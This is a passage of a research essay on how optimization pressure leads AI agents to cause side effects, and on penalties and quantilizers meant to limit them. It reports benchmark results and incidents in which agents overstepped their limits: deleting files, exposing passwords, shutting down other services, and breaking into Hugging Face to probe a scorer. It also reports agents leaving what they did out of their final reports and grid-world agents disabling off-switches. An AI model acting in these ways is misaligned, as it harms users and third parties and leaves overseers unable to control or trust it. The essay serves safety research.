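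For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*², so that one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. A chatbot that gave such answers once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise its average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.0002 bits, so even a heavy penalty on divergence would offset little of that gain. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would take at least 50 nats, or about 72 bits.

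Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimization achieves nothing. The chatbot remains about as useful as it was, as long as true utility isn't heavy-tailed too. Training also won't necessarily find such a chatbot, since there are many other ways to earn a high reward.

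If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit, provided that utility has no upper bound. To check whether errors are light-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two publicly available reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A chatbot that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, at a divergence of about 13 nats. But they doubt that errors are independent of utility, and future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

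These experiments measure the quality of text. A chatbot that writes a worse summary has missed what people wanted, but it hasn't necessarily disturbed anything outside the conversation.

### Patterns in the way

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests whether agents damage their surroundings in a game played on a grid of cells, which live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns points by building patterns in blue squares or removing red cells, then heads for an exit. The board also contains green patterns, many of them fragile, that are worth no points.

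To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the board run for 1,000 more steps after the agent finished, and did the same for a copy the agent never touched. They then calculated how far, on average, the green cells would have to move to turn one result into the other, which in effect measures overwriting.

Agents trained only to score points completed an average of 48% of the building task and did 35% of the maximum possible damage to the green patterns. On the removal task, they completed 76% and did 27% of the possible damage. Early in training, side effects fell by 30–50% as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, the agents kept improving at the tasks, but their side effects stopped falling.

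Greater skill at the same task therefore reduced the damage for a while and then made little difference. Wainwright and Eckersley give two reasons for the damage: the agents made mistakes, and their rewards gave them no reason to spare the green patterns. More training on the same rewards can correct only the mistakes. On boards where the agent only had to reach the exit, the easiest route often ran through a fragile pattern. Agents with a mild penalty for changing the board almost never found the exit, yet they did about as much damage as agents that reached it 64% of the time.

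The green patterns were mostly obstacles rather than something the agents could use, so the game provides little evidence about competition for resources. Two follow-ups mainly test penalties for side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that an agent can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it, because the cells around the agent freeze. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out how hard it is to define a measure of side effects that works in many settings.

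### The same model with different instructions

Language-model agents can run commands, edit files and send messages, so an agent can finish a job and also change things nobody asked it to change. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder of five files. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted all five, though only two were junk and one held the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

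Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 tests on 500 such scenarios. The matched pairs differed only in whether the request stated what the user had agreed to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. Removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model they compared this way.

Permissions mattered as well. The rate ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% in three frameworks that let the model act freely, and from 0.2% to 4.5% in one that asked the user before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the framework. The frameworks differ in more than their permissions, but differences in training can't explain a 25-fold difference within one model. Rates also differed between models by up to 16 percentage points within the same framework.

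*SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorized extra actions in 19.5% of harmless coding tasks, across four agents and five models. In one task, all four agents exposed live passwords while moving a database. The scenarios were designed to bring out this behavior, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble in office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and compares every change with a list of what the user had authorized. One ambiguous request is to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two such emails. The models were told to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, but they went ahead without asking in 38.8% of these cases. On the other tasks, they made unauthorized changes in 8.4% of runs.

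Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts any change as a violation when the request is ambiguous. But even on unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. Unauthorized changes were about twice as common when the task involved linked items, such as a recurring meeting, or related records in several tools. This fits the earlier conclusion that side effects depend on how the target connects to everything else.

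### When the usual way is blocked

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates conflicts over resources. In each of its 268 cases, a program or booking already occupies something the agent needs, such as computer memory or a meeting room. Xie and colleagues checked that the agent's task would normally fail while the resource was occupied and succeed once it was free. A careful agent would look for a way around the conflict and, if it found none, ask the user what to do.

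Across 17 models, the agent completed its own task and caused an existing task to fail in 44.5% of runs. In 31.9% of those runs, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. One model needed a graphics processor to start a training job, so it shut down a service that was using the processor and reported only that training had begun. Another model canceled a team's recurring meeting to book the room for a client.

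Telling the agents not to affect existing tasks reduced the takeovers but didn't end them, while explicit permission to stop other programs increased them. A perfect instruction might have prevented more of them, but most people wouldn't think to tell an assistant not to cancel strangers' meetings.

This is a practical case of the shared budget from the theory of omitted attributes. Interference helps most when the direct method almost always fails, as in the earlier calculation of when an agent should risk seeking power.

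Agents deliberately interfered in 57.1% of runs, more often than they completed a takeover. The difference includes runs where the agent tried to seize the resource but failed at its own task, or where the existing task survived. A more capable agent with the same tendencies would presumably succeed more often and so do more damage. But the damage could fall if greater ability also made the agent better at finding ways to do its task without seizing the resource.

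### Better models on the same tasks

*Task Success Is Not Enough* gives little sign that stronger models cause more side effects on the same tasks, as we would expect if damage simply grew with ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized changes in 5.5% of runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%, although their success rates were close, at 85.6% and 90.5%. Across all 11 models, the correlation between success and unauthorized changes is about 0.07. With so few models and such similar success rates, this rules out a strong, simple relationship but not a weak one.

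*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks much more likely to cause harm. In one, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without duplicating them. The agent meets this condition by emptying the first file, which nobody asked it to change. Four leading agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but in 58.2% of runs they both succeeded and caused the harm the task was testing for.

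The second figure is so high because of how Chen and colleagues built the test. They reworded ordinary tasks, up to five times each, until one of four weaker agents completed the task but also did harm, then kept the best 150 of 1,046 examples. Human reviewers judged 84% of a sample from the final set to be valid. The results show that stronger agents cause these harms too, but not how common the harms are in everyday work.

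The table compares models from the same company. For the office tasks, it gives the share of runs with an unauthorized change, and for the coding tasks, the share in which the agent succeeded and also did harm.

| Test | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | GPT-5.4-mini: 17.4% | GPT-5.4: 7.5% |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Gemini 3 Flash: 12.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 5.5% |
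| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 12.4% | Claude Opus 4.6: 13.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8: 72.0% | Claude Opus 5: 56.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5-Pro: 53.7% | GPT-5.6-Sol: 50.7% |

The larger or newer model did less damage in four of the five pairs. The last difference is smaller than the margin of error, but the drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is nearly three times its standard error. Opus 5 also completed almost as many tasks as Opus 4.8, so it didn't avoid harm by failing more often.

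These comparisons don't show why the better models were safer. Those models may have inferred the user's intent more accurately, or their developers may have trained them more carefully to stay within bounds. Either way, greater ability doesn't have to bring more side effects on tasks of this difficulty.

That last condition matters, because the models succeeded on around nine in ten tasks or more, while Bensinger's argument concerns targets that ordinary methods rarely reach. A model that causes few side effects when it can easily do what the user asks might cause many more when it can't. *ClashBench* comes closest to that situation by blocking the usual method, and interference was common there.

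### Accidents outside the laboratory

Some of the damage has been real. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased a company's live database and its backup during a migration. Both agents were doing routine work, and their users presumably wanted to keep the data.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged in August that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. On that account, they broke in to learn about their own test and needed no hostility toward Hugging Face to do so.

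Ability mattered here, since a weak agent couldn't have broken in. It increases the damage an agent can do, whether or not it makes the agent more likely to do any. But the outcome also depended on how the evaluation defined success and what the agents could reach. One incident isn't enough to separate these causes, because there is no comparable case with a weaker agent or tighter limits.

### Bits that nobody has counted

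No study has measured how many bits of control an agent exerts over the outside world. Gao and colleagues measure divergence, but only in a chatbot's answers. The agent tests count the runs in which something went wrong. SafeLife compares the world with and without the agent, but it measures how far cells have moved rather than how much their probabilities have changed.

Bits would also be an awkward unit for side effects. In a test where nothing else touches the files, a file is certain to survive unless the agent deletes it, so any chance that the agent deletes it makes the KL divergence from the baseline infinite. Even when the divergence is finite, as with the spare switches, it wouldn't measure harm.

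Researchers could still test whether harder targets lead to more disturbance without measuring it in bits. They would keep the agent, its permissions and its surroundings the same, make its usual methods less and less likely to work, and count the unrequested changes in the runs that succeed. *ClashBench* could be a starting point, since Xie and colleagues have already checked that each task can be completed once the resource is free. Researchers could leave the existing task running in every version and vary only how much of the resource remains for the agent.

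## Can a hard target be hit while the rest of the world is left alone?

One remedy for side effects is to add a clause to the target that tells the optimizer to change nothing else. Naiff and Goel (2023) call this clause the "do nothing else" part in *Low-impact agency*, their review of attempts to design AI that has little effect on the world. They describe low impact as elusive to formalize.

The addition makes the target smaller, so it demands more control rather than less. Let *S* be the event that a plan succeeds and *N* the event that it changes nothing else. Then

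$$-\log_2 P(S \text{ and } N) = -\log_2 P(S) - \log_2 P(N \mid S)$$

Suppose one plan in a million succeeds, and one successful plan in 1,000 changes nothing else. Finding a plan that succeeds takes about 20 bits of selection, and finding one that also leaves the rest of the world alone takes about 30. Filling a hard drive without disturbing anything else takes almost no extra selection, because nearly every way of copying data leaves the rest of the world alone. A task that needs a new chip factory could take much more.

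These bits count plans. If we count outcomes instead, leaving something alone may take no bits, because it would have stayed the same without the optimizer. Garrabrant's least disturbance counts outcomes, so it can be small even when hardly any available plan achieves it.

A strong optimizer may therefore find a careful plan when a weak optimizer would find only careless plans. But nothing makes it choose the careful plan unless its objective favors that plan, so researchers have tried adding a penalty for side effects.

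### Which changes count

Taken literally, "change nothing else" rules out every plan, since even a sneeze can eventually change the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The AI serves him apricots instead of biscuits, which helps tip his vote, and his vote decides the result. They don't want to count this as high impact, since any small event could have swung such a close election.

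A usable penalty therefore has to compare probabilities as they look in advance. It also needs a baseline to compare with and a coarse-graining that determines which differences count. (Without a coarse-graining, the KL divergence would be infinite, since the AI is certainly on in one case and certainly off in the other.)

The AI that Armstrong and Levinstein propose maximizes

$$U = u - \mu R$$

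where *u* scores the task, *R* measures impact and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never came on because the signal to start it failed. For the coarse-graining, they would use millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_v \left| P(v \mid \text{on}) - P(v \mid \text{off}) \right|$$

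where *v* is a complete set of values for all these variables. *R* is the largest change in the probability of any one set.

This formula can miss large changes. Suppose the variables are 20 fair switches, and the AI forces one of them on. Each pattern of switches had a probability of about one in a million, which now either doubles or falls to zero, so *R* is about one in a million. Even forcing ten switches gives an *R* of about 0.001. With billions of variables, an AI could control many of them with almost no penalty. Adding up the changes over all patterns would solve this problem, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the formula.

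Choosing the variables still requires value judgments, because the AI could change anything the list leaves out. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing something on a long and varied list. They concede that an AI that already controlled the world could set the variables however it wanted.

Choosing *μ* is also difficult. Developers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But the AI might stay idle for a million small steps, then become dangerous at the next one without ever having been useful. There may be no safe setting, because people would discuss anything the AI visibly did, and their reactions could affect economic policy or later AI research.

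A low-impact AI would also refuse to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, since saving the planet would change a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, each of which calculates one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser. Each acts as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and the AI's answer would make little difference. Because both are in fact on, the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can see that the other is on.

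Another suggestion is to compare only worlds in which the task succeeded. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random pick would replace its advice if the AI were switched off. The penalty then compares the world in which the AI picked the best stock with one in which the random pick happened to be the best. A random pick succeeds with probability 1 in 1,000, so the AI can exert about 10 bits of optimization without penalty, provided it does nothing beyond what success implies. In the earlier formula for the KL divergence of an optimizer that always succeeds, this method penalizes only the second term.

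Armstrong and Levinstein add that success by luck shouldn't be too unlikely, and the earlier ceiling on harm shows why. If the task would succeed by luck only once in a trillion times, the worlds in which it did might all be disasters, and an AI that reproduced one would then incur no penalty. Like the rest of their proposals, this remains a thought experiment.

### A penalty for closing off states

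Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a penalty and tested it in small grid worlds. It discourages an agent from making states of the world harder to reach. Let reach(*x*, *y*) be a number from 0 to 1 that is higher the faster the agent could get from state *x* to state *y*, and 0 if it never could. If *s* is the current state, *b* the baseline state and *N* the number of states, the penalty is

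$$d(s; b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_y \max\big(\mathrm{reach}(b,y) - \mathrm{reach}(s,y),\ 0\big)$$

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, with gains ignored. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus the penalty multiplied by a weight *β*.

A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can break 99 more without increasing the penalty. Relative reachability does better, but how much better depends on how we count states. Suppose a state is just a list of which vases are broken, and we ignore how long it takes to reach each state. Breaking the first vase makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2. The second vase adds 1/4, the third 1/8 and the tenth only about 0.001, so the agent still has almost no reason to spare the hundredth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving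 more weight to the states that people care about reaching, but someone would then have to teach the agent what people value.

The choice of baseline led to some odd behavior. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change. An agent like this tries to keep the world from changing, even when it isn't the cause of the change.

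In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. This time the baseline was the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase was broken in the baseline.

Both problems disappeared with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Relative reachability then performed nearly as well as possible in both tests, and in a third where the agent had to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. However, Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight values of *β* for each test, using a hidden score that already counted the side effects. Developers wouldn't have such a score for an unfamiliar task.

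Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, either. If an agent driving along a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in it. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside very small worlds.

### A penalty for changing what the agent could do

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. Spilling paint on a factory floor makes it harder to achieve many goals unrelated to paint. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of other goals may therefore also preserve its ability to do what its designers want, even if nobody has specified that correctly.

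The designers supply some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most that the agent could earn under auxiliary reward *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

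For example, suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals and could earn 10 under each if it did nothing. An action that changed these amounts to 7 and 12 would change them by a total of 5 out of 20, or 0.25. With *λ* at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the action would reduce the agent's reward by 0.17.

The penalty applies to gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, because an agent facing shutdown could increase its ability to pursue almost any goal by disabling the off-switch. In the tests, an agent penalized only for losses did disable it. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can make it harder for an agent to make changes people want.

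Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small grid worlds. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. An agent with the new penalty, which could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, avoided these side effects. It also rescued a vase and didn't put it back, and it didn't interfere with a pallet moving toward a person. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce careful behavior. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test, because it looked only one step ahead and most of the effect came later.

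When *λ* was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the agent's ability to earn any auxiliary reward to zero. The net reward for finishing was 1 − *λ*, which is negative.

The penalty depends on what the agent could do, so it can miss a loss to people that doesn't affect the agent's abilities. When random goals cover every state of a small grid, almost any change affects at least one goal. In a larger world, the designers would have to choose the goals, and the penalty would miss changes to anything those goals didn't depend on.

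By 2022, Turner had tested the method in more complex worlds based on the Game of Life. He reports in his thesis that it worked there without reducing performance on the task. Yet he writes that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that misaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course.

Even a good penalty works only if developers use it. A cautious agent gets less done, so competing companies have a reason to lower *λ*, and one company that lowers it too far could undo the benefit of the others' caution. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact.

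*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts this kind of penalty to language-model agents. Several overseers compare each action with a cautious default, and the method automatically adjusts the penalty's weight as failures occur.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

Another approach is to limit how hard the AI optimizes instead of measuring its side effects. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, called such an agent a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution over actions or plans, which might reflect how likely a person would be to choose each one. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities. In MIRI's example, a maximizer that wants to win money on the stock market might cause a crash without regard for the consequences. A quantilizer with a base distribution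 modeled on people is unlikely to do so if people hardly ever would.

No plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If *B*(*π*) is the base probability of plan *π*, *Q*(*π*) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and *h*(*π*) ≥ 0 is the harm it does, then

$$\sum_\pi Q(\pi)\,h(\pi) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q} \sum_\pi B(\pi)\,h(\pi)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

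Picking a plan from the top fraction *q* takes log₂(1/*q*) bits of selection. Suppose a plan drawn from the base distribution has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster.

| Bits of selection | Fraction *q* | Highest possible risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | no limit below certainty |

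The guarantee stops limiting the risk just before 30 bits. At 40 bits, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1,100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Nothing in the method then prevents it from choosing a dangerous plan every time, although the actual risk may still be low, since harmful plans may rank no higher than other plans.

The same limit applies to the chance of success. If one plan in 1,000 from the base would work, a quantilizer needs about 10 bits of selection to succeed reliably. If only one in a trillion would work, it needs about 40 bits, and the guarantee stops being useful well before that. A harder target can therefore remove the protection even though harm is neither the AI's goal nor its designers' intention.

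How hard a target is here depends on what the trusted source can do. In an earlier example, human researchers had a 1 in 10 chance of inventing fast brain emulation within a century. An AI that could sample research programs like theirs and pick from the best tenth would be at most ten times as risky as they are. But nobody knows how to sample century-long research programs.

Bensinger's random draw is a kind of quantilizer whose base is all possible plans and whose top fraction is the plans that work. If he is right, the result is deadly because we have no reason to trust plans drawn from that base.

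Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee. The winner's density, *nx*^(*n*−1), is never above *n*, so picking the best of *n* answers can make any answer at most *n* times as likely. A penalty on KL divergence sets no such limit. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, a chatbot gave one-in-a-trillion answers once in 100,000 times with almost no divergence. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000 could give those answers at most once in a billion times.

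### Where the guarantee fails

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilizing to taking an apple from a large heap with only one rotten apple, but it also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Suppose developers train a model to imitate human plans, and it produces disastrous ones once in a million times instead of once in a billion. The guarantee then runs out at 20 bits instead of 30. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in a billion, reviewers would have to check about three billion plans without finding a disastrous one, and be able to recognize one if they saw it.

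The guarantee also covers only the average. If an AI takes a one-in-a-million risk a million times, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

The bound also assumes that whatever the ranking leaves out can only be harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee. Ordinary human plans might look harmless on average because their hidden benefits offset their hidden harms, and selecting among them could keep the harms and lose the benefits.

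Random selection doesn't remove the tendency to seek power, either, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it covers. But if only one in a million trusted plans involved seeking power, 10 bits of selection could raise the chance of choosing such a plan to at most about one in 1,000. This bound holds for every goal, whereas the paper's results concern how decisions vary with an agent's goals.

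MIRI argues that a quantilizer, unlike the AI with the cauldron, would avoid building a maximizer to do its work if the base distribution made that step very unlikely. However, *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

Carey tested the method in three simple games, with human play as the base and a flawed score as the objective. In a pinball game, for example, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Agents trained to maximize the flawed score exploited it in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. But only one quantilizer, which imitated the top 1% of human runs in a hopping game, clearly beat an agent that copied human play. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the copying agent.

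Marklund and colleagues' result that a little optimization can help even with a poor proxy also favors restraint. But restraint is harder to maintain over long tasks, because they require many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and a person would take each of them one time in 1,000. The person would then take all three one time in a billion. An agent that applied 10 bits of selection at each step could take all three every time, because 10 bits narrows the choice to the top 1 in 1,024 of what the person might do, and each step by itself is common enough to fill that fraction.

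MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Selecting whole plans instead of single steps would restore the bound. But for 20 bits of selection, the quantilizer would have to draw about a million complete plans from the trusted source and score each one before anyone carried it out.
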